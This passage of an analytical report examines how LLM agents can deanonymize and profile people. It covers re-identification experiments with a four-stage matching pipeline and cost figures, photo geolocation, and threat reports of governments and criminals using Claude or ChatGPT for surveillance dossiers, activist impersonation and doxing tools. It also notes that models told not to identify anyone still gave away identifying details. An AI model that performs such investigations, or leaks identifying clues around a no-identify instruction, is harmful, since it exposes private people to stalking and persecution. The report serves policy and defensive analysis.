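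Kaspersky counts only software that meets the Coalition's definition of stalkerware. An abuser who switches to a family-locating app or hides a tracking tag in a car drops out of its figures but is still spying. Such switching seems the most plausible explanation for much of the decline, because the wish to monitor partners doesn't appear to have weakened. In Kaspersky's surveys, 38% of respondents in 2024 thought secret monitoring was acceptable in some circumstances, up from 17% in 2021. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has followed a group of abusers to see which tools they gave up and what they used instead. Regulators' actions against sellers may also have contributed to the decline.

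If abusers do switch like this, the use of any one tool is a poor measure of how many people are spying. Some users of an LLM that can investigate people might be new to spying, while others might have switched from stalkerware or trackers, so a forecast of its use is not a forecast of additional victims.

### One known target

The groups that took up Metasploit and Cobalt Strike mostly wanted money or secrets, and they attacked many organizations. Stalkerware users want to know what one particular person is doing. Kaspersky's 2019 report contrasts them with people who spread mass threats such as adware: "Every target is being stalked and chosen on purpose."

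The users are also much more ordinary. Whittaker says anyone with a credit card can buy stalkerware, and found that customers included serving military personnel and sitting appeals court judges. A British television documentary featuring Whittaker reported growing use by people under 30 in abusive relationships. Most of these people would never have looked at a hacking forum or read a research paper.

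Unlike Cobalt Strike, stalkerware seems to have had no first wave of skilled users, because its makers built it for unskilled buyers from the start. Those buyers had to learn that the product existed, be willing to use it, pay for it, and get hold of the target's phone, but a shortage of code didn't hold them back.

A partner can easily get hold of the phone. In the 2024 interviews, 52% of respondents said they had full access to their partner's phone, and another 23% had access to everything except a few protected apps. Getting hold of it is close to impossible for a stranger, so the need for physical access protects nearly everyone from stalkerware installed by people they don't know.

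LLM-based OSINT has no such requirement, since it starts from what a person has posted in public. Its users could investigate a stranger who annoyed them online as easily as someone they live with. They would learn less than they would from stalkerware, because they couldn't read private messages, but the target would have no app or tracking tag to find.

Some people already pay others to do this kind of investigating. Kaspersky's 2026 study found a growing number of doxing services on dark web forums, which dig up and expose someone's private details for $50 to $4,000. In its survey of 7,600 people in 19 countries, 5.4% said that someone had doxed them. Customers of these services have a target and a motive but lack the skill or the time. They currently pay several times the monthly price of the cheapest stalkerware for a single search.

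## What LLM-based OSINT can do and what it costs

Doxing services charge at least $50 to investigate one person. In published experiments, LLM agents have identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts for a few dollars each. The agents' accuracy depends heavily on whom the researchers asked about, and the best-known results come from tests on people who are easier to find than most.

### Putting a name to an account

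Researchers can't check whether an agent has correctly identified a truly anonymous account, because they don't know who owns it. Lermen and colleagues therefore tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarized each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to them, such as names, usernames, personal websites and their own software projects. It kept employers, universities, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web and tried to identify the person from this summary.

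The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. These figures add up to 337, one short of the total. Its recall, the share of true matches it found, was 67%. Its precision, the share of its claimed matches that were true, was 90%. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. Of 36 software engineers who had posted in a careers forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Many of the engineers had written about their work in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project, so the agent had little to search for.

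Lermen and colleagues expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify than those in their Hacker News sample, since people who link to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide and have probably shared more about themselves. But the editing also made the sample harder to identify in one way, by removing the kind of slip real people make, such as Ulbricht's email address.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created test cases with known answers in another way. They picked 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for answering strangers' questions, and had an LLM write an invented interview with each, based on facts from their web pages but without their names. They then told 15 combinations of model and settings to identify the interviewees. The five best named 47% to 48% correctly, and two of those five used open models. Three open models named 15% to 28% without searching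 the web, from what they had learned in training.

Real interviews gave a much lower figure. Wen and Li also tested all 1,250 transcripts published by Anthropic and could confirm a match for only 43, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 identifiable transcripts from the same collection. Wen and Li used a smaller model on the real transcripts than on most of the invented ones, which may explain part of the gap. The invented interviews were also all based on people with informative web pages, whereas most of the real ones were with ordinary working people who may have had none.

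### Matching whole collections of accounts

An agent that searches the web for one person at a time is slow and fairly expensive. Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline for large collections, which also let them measure how much each part of the process contributed. In the main test, they searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. A stalker who knows who someone is and wants to find what they post under another name faces the same problem.

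The system works in four stages:

- **Extract.** An LLM reads each person's posts or profile and writes a summary of the facts that might identify them, such as jobs, schools and interests.
- **Search.** An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the person it is looking for.
- **Reason.** A cheap LLM picks the likeliest of the 100 or declines to choose. A more capable one then examines that pair closely.
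- **Calibrate.** The more capable model gives its confidence in the match, and the attacker keeps only matches above a chosen level. A higher level means fewer matches but more reliable ones.

For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the old Netflix attack to compare attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. When 99% of claimed matches had to be correct, the Netflix method identified 0.1% of the people, extraction and search alone identified 4.4%, and the full system identified 45.1%.

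The 45.1% is shaky. It represents about 445 correct matches, so 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, and a couple more or fewer errors can change the result a lot. In a separate analysis of how the number of candidates affects results, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same 89,000 accounts and the same precision. At 90% precision the two analyses agree closely, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

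At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Extending that trend gives about 45% for a million candidates, though Lermen and colleagues have not tested a pool that large.

Two further tests used Reddit users whose histories Lermen and colleagues cut in half, so that they knew which halves belonged together. In one, they separated 9,781 people's posts in the main film forum from their posts in smaller ones, and let the system see only their opinions of films. It matched 8.5% of them at 90% precision. It matched 3.1% of people who had discussed only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. In the other test, they separated each person's older posts from their newer ones, leaving a year's gap, and the system matched 67% at the same precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's official and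 secret accounts, so these tests are easier than real life in that respect.

The second Reddit test also relied on a calibration method that compares many proposed matches with one another. The method doesn't work for someone interested in a single account, who has no other matches to compare.

The abstract of Lermen and colleagues' version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the same method and conclusion but gives no figures and omits the test on older and newer posts.

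### Why rare matches produce wrong names

In the main tests on both systems, everyone had a match to find. Outside a laboratory, many people whom an attacker looks up will have no matching account or no useful web page, and any name the tool gives for them will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match. T is the rate at which the attack finds that match, and M is the rate at which it picks a wrong one when a true one exists. F is the rate at which it claims a match for someone who has none. The fraction divides correct claims by all claims.

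Suppose an accurate tool has T = 0.45 and M = F = 0.005 (invented figures). If half the targets have a match, its precision is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 98%. If only 1% have one, the same tool's precision is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00005 + 0.00495), or about 47%.

A hypothetical company screens 100,000 forum accounts to find the 1,000 that belong to its employees. The tool names the right employee for 450 of those accounts and the wrong employee for five. It also attaches employees' names to 495 of the 99,000 accounts that belong to outsiders. More than half of the 950 names it returns are wrong.

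Someone trying to unmask a single account often has much better odds. A man who is sure that one of his 30 colleagues writes an anonymous blog has a small pool of candidates, and if he is right, π is effectively 1. If the author is a stranger, the tool can only return no match or wrongly name a colleague. The odds therefore depend on how much the user already knows, and a jealous partner may overestimate that.

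The consequences of wrong matches also depend on who uses the list and how. A fraudster who sends personalized messages to all 950 people loses very little on the 500 wrong ones, but an employer or a police force that acts on the same list harms hundreds of innocent people.

Wen and Li's work on the real interviews shows this effect. Their tool was confident about a named individual in 61 transcripts at first, and in 11 more when they reran it on some of the others. They then repeated the search and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 42 of the 72. An answer that changes between runs may sometimes be right, but a user who ran the search once would not have known that it was unstable.

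#### One match in 10,000

Mass screening can still work if the attacker demands very high confidence and accepts finding few people. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users without a match to their test and used the formula to extrapolate to rarer matches. They calculated that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system without the final calibration stage would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

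A test on 5,000 people is too small to establish that result. For nine in ten claims to be true when matches are that rare, the tool can make only about one false claim per million people without a match. The result must come from a confidence level at which the system made no false claims among the 5,000, but a true rate of 6 in 10,000 could also produce that. At 6 in 10,000, the formula gives a precision of about 1.5% instead of 90%. Nobody has yet shown that mass screening for rare matches is reliable. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are very rare, and offer the finding as a conjecture.

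### Profiles, photographs and movements

Someone who already knows who runs an account may want to know what its posts reveal taken together. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system of four LLM agents that collect a user's posts, extract personal details, and check them for contradictions. For 250 very active Reddit users, who had written about 860 posts and comments each, it produced an average of 86 details per person. Over half were sensitive, such as health problems or family troubles.

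Fewer than 5% of the users had stated anything that directly identified them. Du and colleagues took the ten who looked easiest to identify and entered their details into LinkedIn's search filters by hand. Each search left fewer than five profiles, and one left a single person, found through location, occupation, education and gender alone. Users who shared the most sensitive material tended to share the least identifying material, which suggests that many were being careful, though this doesn't protect them from someone who already knows the account is theirs.

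Agents can also repeat some classic attacks without an expert to design the method. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents a few film ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and asked them to find the person who gave those ratings among 1,000 Netflix users. With only two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method and 53.3% for an agent using Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time.

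Ko and colleagues also tested an agent with web access on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They chose 40 histories with plenty of local and personal detail, and the agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. In another experiment, with invented records, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases when asked only for an ordinary analysis, not a name, so some people may learn an identity they weren't looking for.

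#### Where a photograph was taken

General-purpose models can estimate a photograph's location from its contents alone. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 pictures around California that imitated what people post, including selfies and photographs of homes. On average, the reasoning models they tested placed about 12% of the pictures within 564 meters on the first guess, close enough to count as a precise location under California's privacy law. GPT-5 placed 22% that close in three guesses. The models were about twice as accurate as 268 people without special training, recruited online. Pictures taken at private homes were harder to locate than those taken elsewhere, and reflections in cars and windows were harder still.

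Specialist software used to look better than general models at working out where a photo was taken, but part of its lead came from a flaw in the tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that many test photos were by photographers whose other photos were in the software's reference collection, so the software could recognize the photographer rather than the place. When they removed those photographers from the collection, the share of Flickr photos that the best specialist system placed within a kilometer fell from 33% to 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which uses no such collection, placed 24%, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17%. An untrained person therefore loses little accuracy by using an ordinary assistant, unless they already have a collection of photos by the same photographer with known locations.

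#### Where a phone has been

Data brokers sell records of phones' movements with the names removed. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could restore the names. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location data around their real homes and workplaces. The agents worked out the two addresses, looked up the home in a national register of buildings, searched directories for residents, and checked the most likely person against employers' sites and social media. The agents named 18 of the 43 people correctly and one wrongly.

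This study is especially useful because Thees and colleagues didn't choose people for being visible online. Searching by hand, they judged that only 25 of the 43 could be singled out from public sources, and the agents found 72% of those 25. A 2007 study named about 5% of drivers by looking up their home addresses in a telephone directory. Thees and colleagues ran each case once and only in Switzerland, and real location data might be messier than theirs.

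### Failures and refusals

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, cited by Lermen and colleagues, found in 2024 that LLMs often recognized people from Wikipedia text but that even the best models struggled with anonymized court decisions. Those models are now old, and it is unclear how well a current agent with web search would do on the same decisions. Courts can also remove details from rulings more thoroughly than most people remove them from their own posts.

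However well an agent reasons, it depends on what the web holds about the person. In Wen and Li's experiment, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors on average but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, research topic and publications point to one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. A model gave the right name 91% of the time once that name had appeared in its search results, but even the best set-up got the name into the results for only 53% of the interviews.

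Models often offer several candidate names, and Wen and Li found that for the six strongest set-ups, between 18% and 45% of these were correct. Among the names that those models marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. A beginner can read these labels as easily as an expert, so the models supply some of the judgment that a novice lacks. Some labels are less reliable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it marked a name as high confidence, and 97% of the time when it marked one as very high.

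Refusal rates vary. Luo and colleagues found that Claude models seldom gave an address for a photograph, while most of the other models usually did. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no name for 22 of 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews, but that count doesn't separate refusals from failed searches. Wen and Li explicitly asked for the interviewee's identity, and their best set-ups still named nearly half of the interviewees, so refusals can't have stopped those models often.

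Wen and Li also tested a standing instruction not to identify anyone, of the kind a company might add. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, named someone in 139. Among the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in some detail, such as their employer or field of research. A user could often type that description into a search engine. In 37% of these answers, the model had come across the right name while searching.

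### What a search costs

The studies report these costs and times, using whatever models were available to them.

| Study | Task | Cost per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Profile a Twitter user | $0.59 | 30 seconds |
| Lermen and colleagues | Name a Hacker News user | $1–$4 | Minutes |
| Thees and colleagues | Name a phone's owner from its movements | $2.24 | 17 minutes |
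| Wen and Li | Name an interviewee | Not given | 41 to 258 seconds for the five best set-ups |

Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need about an hour for the work their agents did in 30 seconds. The others didn't time a human investigator, so their claims about saving hours of work are plausible but untested. Wen and Li give no prices, but their five best set-ups read between 54,000 and 115,000 tokens (fragments of words) per interview. Du and colleagues' system read a similar number per person, about 91,000, for 59 cents.

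These prices should fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of LLM performance is falling by about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. If the price of investigating people falls tenfold in a year, which is near the slow end of that range, the Hacker News search that cost $1 to $4 in February 2026 would cost 10 to 40 cents in February 2027.

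This also assumes that the agent needs the same number of steps and that web search fees fall along with the model's price, which they may not. If prices fell only threefold, the same search would cost about 33 cents to $1.33. If the model's price fell 1,000-fold but web search fees did not fall, the fees would make up nearly the whole bill.

A price drop of this size hardly matters to someone investigating one person, who could already afford $4 and may have a consumer assistant subscription that covers the search. It matters a great deal for large jobs. Running the agent on 50,000 accounts would have cost $50,000 to $200,000 at the February prices, and would cost $5,000 to $20,000 at a tenth of those prices. Users who care more about accuracy may instead keep paying the old price for a newer model and get better results.

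### How this differs from an exploit

LLM-based OSINT has no flaw to patch, because it relies on the same reading, searching and comparing that people buy these assistants for. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but can't remove these abilities without ruining the product.

Changing text or pictures before publication is the closest equivalent to a patch, but so far it gives only partial protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in 143 interviews that at least one set-up had originally identified, and at least one still identified 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Photographs may be easier to protect. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited small background clues such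 as street signs, which cut the share of pictures that models placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%.

Neither kind of editing helps with material that is already public, and newer models can infer more from old posts. On the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, which explains part of the gap, but anyone who judged their posts safe by testing them in 2025 would need to test them again.

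An intruder usually knows when an exploit has failed, but a user who gets the wrong name may have no way of telling, because the answer comes with the same sort of supporting evidence as a right one. Wen and Li found that when the right person had appeared in the search results and a model still chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. That person may never have used the site in question, in which case they had no posts to delete and could not have avoided the accusation.

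## Who already uses LLMs to investigate people

Much of the evidence about who uses LLMs against real people comes from threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about accounts they have banned. The companies can see what a banned user typed, so they often know more about the user's methods than a victim or the police would.

The reports cover only the people the companies caught. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so the number of cases doesn't show how common such use is. Another Anthropic study drew on a much larger sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it still leaves out anyone whom both the automated safeguards and the investigators missed.

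The reports also cover some countries far more than others. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so users there break the rules just by logging in. An American agency that buys a monitoring product from an American supplier doesn't break these rules, and it is unlikely to appear in a threat report however it uses the product.

### States and their contractors

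In most of the first cases, people wanted help describing a surveillance tool. GBH (2025) recounts one that OpenAI disclosed in February 2025, in which an operation linked to China used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales pitches. The operation claimed to monitor social media and report on Western protests to Chinese security services. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) covers a small network of accounts, also prompting in Chinese, that did surveillance-themed research and translated messages that seemed meant to manipulate the recipients.

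OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Neither user asked the model to do any monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a government had used either system.

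Other users in the same report tried the simplest form of LLM-based OSINT, which is asking the model a question. One asked who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. Both attempts failed because the models returned only public information that didn't include the answers. OpenAI thought these were individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it, and called its findings "a limited snapshot".

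Anthropic's September 2026 report describes much more advanced use of its model, Claude. The table shows the cases that involved collecting information on particular people for a government.

| User | What Claude did | Built or prompted |
|---|---|---|
| A religious affairs intelligence desk in China | Translated sources and wrote dossiers on clergy and diaspora figures, including weaknesses that officials could exploit | Prompted, with standard templates |
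| A municipal cyber police unit in China | Ran a monitoring pipeline, queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports | Built |
| A Chinese police academy student | Named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring | Prompted |
| A local state security bureau in China | Wrote daily briefings on overseas dissidents and profiled activists | Prompted, then wrote a manual for colleagues |
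| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Linked identities across platforms, profiled Uyghurs in Syria and drafted recruitment messages | Prompted, using data collected by other software |
| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Wrote surveillance tools and analyzed 155,216 tweets, from which one unit picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Both |
| Another Iran-linked user | Ran an automated OSINT tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Built |
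| A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Wrote software for a national phone-interception platform | Built |

The apparent rapid progress from sales pitches to working systems may partly reflect differences between the two companies' users. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request much like those in the 2025 reports. A user asked for a concept for an AI system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on how to collect it.

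#### An investigator or a programmer

The religious affairs desk used Claude to investigate people by reading sources and writing up what they revealed, while the Malian consultant used it to program a platform. The finished platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and relies on intercepted calls and messages rather than public information, so it isn't OSINT. It does use an LLM to write a dossier on any phone number, but that model runs on the platform's own machines.

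The Iranian units also used LLMs mostly for programming. One unit used Claude to build a tool for unmasking users of a messaging service, a tool for matching phone numbers to identities, and a Firefox extension for collecting people's identities from social networks. Once these tools worked, their operators no longer needed Claude.

The clearest case of LLM-based OSINT is the Iran-linked tool that profiled people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Its operator already had a list of targets and used Claude to collect and analyze public information about them. Most of the Chinese targets were also known by name, as cardinals, activists or leaders of religious groups. The probable contractor's work on Uyghurs came closest to deanonymization. In that case, Claude linked identities across platforms using messages taken from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Governments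 seem to have used LLMs much more to research known people than to identify unknown ones.

#### How much work the model replaced

Anthropic says the religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If that means at least 2,000, the office produces about 90 or more a working day. Its staff can't be checking many of them closely, so most are probably short reports that follow a template. They could still do serious harm, since some of the targets were private citizens and the templates called for scandals and other sources of leverage.

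Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him, since Chinese security services were exposing dissidents' private details before these tools were available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who mentioned a website with sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already found a site matching that description in May 2024 and linked it to a Chinese influence operation.

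#### How good the evidence is

The companies have good evidence of what these users typed, but they know less about who the users were and rarely learn what happened to the people in the dossiers. Anthropic has high confidence that the two Iranian units belonged to the state security apparatus, but only low confidence that a contractor rather than a state agency was behind the operation against Uyghurs in Syria.

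Some of the findings support one another, since both companies separately found users who were watching or harassing the account of Li Ying, a Chinese dissident better known as "Teacher Li". Other claims come only from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wrote that 300 people in one province worked on covert influence operations and that teams there had experimented with open models including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm either claim.

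If the claim about open models is true, the companies can't see much of this work. Klein also says some users moved to open models when Claude's safeguards or Anthropic's bans got in their way. The platform in Mali ran on local models, so it went into use even though Anthropic banned the consultant.

Still, some government offices have clearly reached the adoption stage. The Chinese state security bureau produced its briefings daily and had a manual for using AI, which an office would be unlikely to write for an experiment. The number of other offices doing the same is unknown.

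Anthropic linked another operation to an exiled opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran. The operation collected posts from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. It also had Claude imitate a real activist in conversations with his contacts, and used almost 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. Files like these could leak and endanger people living in Iran, even if the government's opponents hold them.

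### Police, immigration agencies and their suppliers

The municipal police unit in Anthropic's report is the best-documented case of police using an LLM this way. The evidence for American agencies is mostly contracts and procurement papers, which show what an agency paid for or wanted but often not how the software works.

Most of these records concern Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that ICE bought AI social media surveillance software under a five-year, $5.7 million contract, through a company that resells technology to the government. According to Biometric Update, ICE also spent 2025 looking for platforms that would combine social media, public records and commercial databases and monitor large numbers of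 people continuously.

A January 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine lists more of the department's plans. One is a request for information about hiring 30 contractors to gather material from social media and commercial databases and build profiles of individuals. Agencies use such requests only to learn what suppliers could offer, so this one doesn't prove that ICE hired anyone. But it suggests that ICE still expected people to do much of the work.

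The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026) reports that ICE sends private contractors as many as 50,000 names each per month, and that the contractors search databases and use AI to help find the people. Running Lermen and colleagues' agent, which identifies the people behind anonymous accounts, on that many people would cost at most about $200,000 a month. Finding a named person's address is a different task, so the true cost could be quite different, but the estimate is low enough that a contractor might at least try it.

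It is unclear whether any contractor has done so. The "AI" in a contract may be an LLM, but it may also be face recognition or an older program that sorts posts by topic. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing the American Immigration Council, reports that the department had added a pilot called the LIGER GenAI Toolkit to its list of AI systems. The name indicates generative AI, but is general enough that the pilot could just as easily be for drafting memos. The Council also found that some programs the department had marked "inactive" continued inside large platforms from suppliers such as Palantir, so the list is a poor guide to what the agency does.

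The Intercept (2026) found that, in the newest contract, the department agreed in July to pay $15 million for software from ZeroFox, a company that uses AI to look for leaked data on social media and the dark web. Neither the contract nor an internal email explains how ICE will use the software. One ICE official thought it sounded like "inside surveillance". If so, ICE may also use it to investigate its own staff.

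Suppliers are turning LLMs into commercial tools for investigating people. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude posts in batches of about 25, and Claude returned each author's probable location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. The platform's briefings were in formal Arabic, so the customers were probably Gulf governments.

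The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, so the LLM seems to have been added to an existing kind of business. Anthropic found the project at the pilot stage, with no evidence that anyone had used the later steps in the brochure, such as breaking into targets' devices, on real people.

Police and immigration agencies have adopted software for investigating people online, and they mostly buy it. Suppliers have started to build LLMs into it. The evidence that American agencies already use an LLM to search for and match people is weak. Better evidence would probably have to come from technical documents or staff.

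### Criminals

Criminals have a good reason to research their victims. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers in four groups. For one group, an LLM agent looked the people up online and wrote the emails without human help. Although the models were weak by today's standards, 54% of that group clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% for emails the AI wrote with some human help and 12% for generic phishing emails.

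Since then, the better-documented examples of tailored messages have come from spies. A small group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm and drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to take part in paid consultations. One user uploaded screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile and told the model to use them to personalize the email. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone sent the emails. A Russian-speaking espionage group in Anthropic's report went further, using AI to collect public information and build lists of people to phish.

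The fraudsters in the same reports mostly did not research individuals. They chose a type of person and waited to see who answered. A scam probably run from Cambodia used paid advertisements to reach Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and a chatbot talked to those who responded. Another network, which OpenAI had exposed in 2025, looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and replied to their posts about golf. The first scam did estimate how much money it could take from each victim, but it based those estimates on its own dealings with them.

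A Chinese app studio ran a scam on its dating apps without needing to research its targets. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people who believed the personas were real. The users had come to the apps on their own and told the personas about their lives. An agent that researches people for a few dollars each would add little to a scam like this, although it might help a thief who is after one rich victim.

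Extortionists investigate organizations more than people. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the campaign hit at least 17 organizations, including healthcare and emergency services, and some ransom demands reached six figures. The hacker threatened to release personal data but didn't need to know much about the people in it.

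Some criminals sell information about individuals. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacker who combined several stolen French databases, one with about 400,000 telecom customers, into a searchable service. The same person ran a shop that sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' details and a map of their addresses. The search service is a packaged tool for looking people up, but it searches stolen records and needs no LLM to run, even if one helped to write it.

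Criminals have adopted LLMs for writing, translating and chatting with victims, mostly by prompting ordinary models. Their use of LLMs to investigate individuals seems to be at an earlier stage, somewhere between reproduction and packaging. The evidence is only moderately good, because OpenAI relies largely on what scammers said about their own success, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The doxing services that Kaspersky found on the dark web could save a lot of work by using LLM agents, but a seller who already used them would have no reason to tell customers.

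### Individuals

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker acting alone for a political cause used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 organizations. In one theft, the hacker took from a campaign management platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

The hacktivist then built a search engine for doxing that combined the stolen files with older leaks. Its tens of millions of rows included national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy.

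Like the French criminal's service, this site is outside the definition of OSINT, because its data came from break-ins. But one person did the programming, and visitors needed only to type in a name. Withholding a research paper's code would have made no difference, since the hacktivist had a model to write the code. Anthropic doesn't report how many people used the site.

Other examples only demonstrate what individuals could do. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected camera glasses to a face search engine and an LLM, and identified strangers they met in public. They demonstrated the system, I-XRAY, but didn't release it. Two years later, Hunterbrook's journalists got Meta's Muse to unmask accounts without building anything. The packaging stage is therefore over for individuals, at least when the assistant agrees to help.

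The threat reports contain very little about jealous partners or people with a grudge. In nearly every case in Anthropic's section on surveillance, the operators were state-aligned organizations. But investigators look for notable and novel campaigns, so they would probably miss a stalker. Someone who asks an assistant about an ex-partner's new account sends one or two messages, which look much like those of a recruiter or an old friend.

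The evidence therefore doesn't show whether many or few ordinary people already use LLMs to investigate others. Stalkerware use also went uncounted in its early years. LLM use may be easier to trace, because many assistants save their users' conversations, and a prosecutor who has a suspect's phone can read them.

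## Whether withholding slows adoption

Nothing in the threat reports suggests that any of the governments, contractors or criminals in them relied on a researcher's code. They asked a model questions or had it write the tools they wanted. But the reports can't show whether withholding works, because they leave out everyone who looked for a ready-made tool, found none and gave up. Detecting those people requires comparing techniques that researchers released early with similar ones they held back. Software flaws allow that comparison, since some researchers announce a flaw at once and others wait for the vendor.

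### Two studies of early disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Mitra and Ransbotham, compares full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor or security companies first. Mitra and Ransbotham used 2.4 billion alerts raised in 2006 and 2007 at 960 firms whose networks were monitored by a security company. According to Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper, they combined the alerts with the US National Vulnerability Database to identify the kind of flaw each attack used. They then fitted three statistical models to estimate how attacks on a flaw spread from firm to firm, how likely a firm was to suffer its first attack on any given day, and how many attacks there were.

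Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner, and attackers reached more firms. The attacks also died away sooner, so the total number stayed about the same. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws became public together, so attackers may deliberately strike while security staff are stretched.

In LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham argue that attacks ended sooner under full disclosure because attackers drop an attack once it stops working. On that reading, full disclosure also made defenders act faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The explanation is plausible, but the sensors recorded attacks, not repairs. Attackers who started sooner may have worked through the easy targets sooner.

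*Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, also used data on repairs. Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, paid for the study and supplied data from nearly 500 organizations, covering 13 million devices. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, contributed records of attacks. Cyentia, a research firm, analyzed almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

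Cyentia found that attacks on a flaw came 98 days earlier on average when its exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. The previous volume in the series put the gap at 47 days. The two groups diverge over time, so longer studies produce bigger gaps, and the analysts advise against dwelling on either figure.

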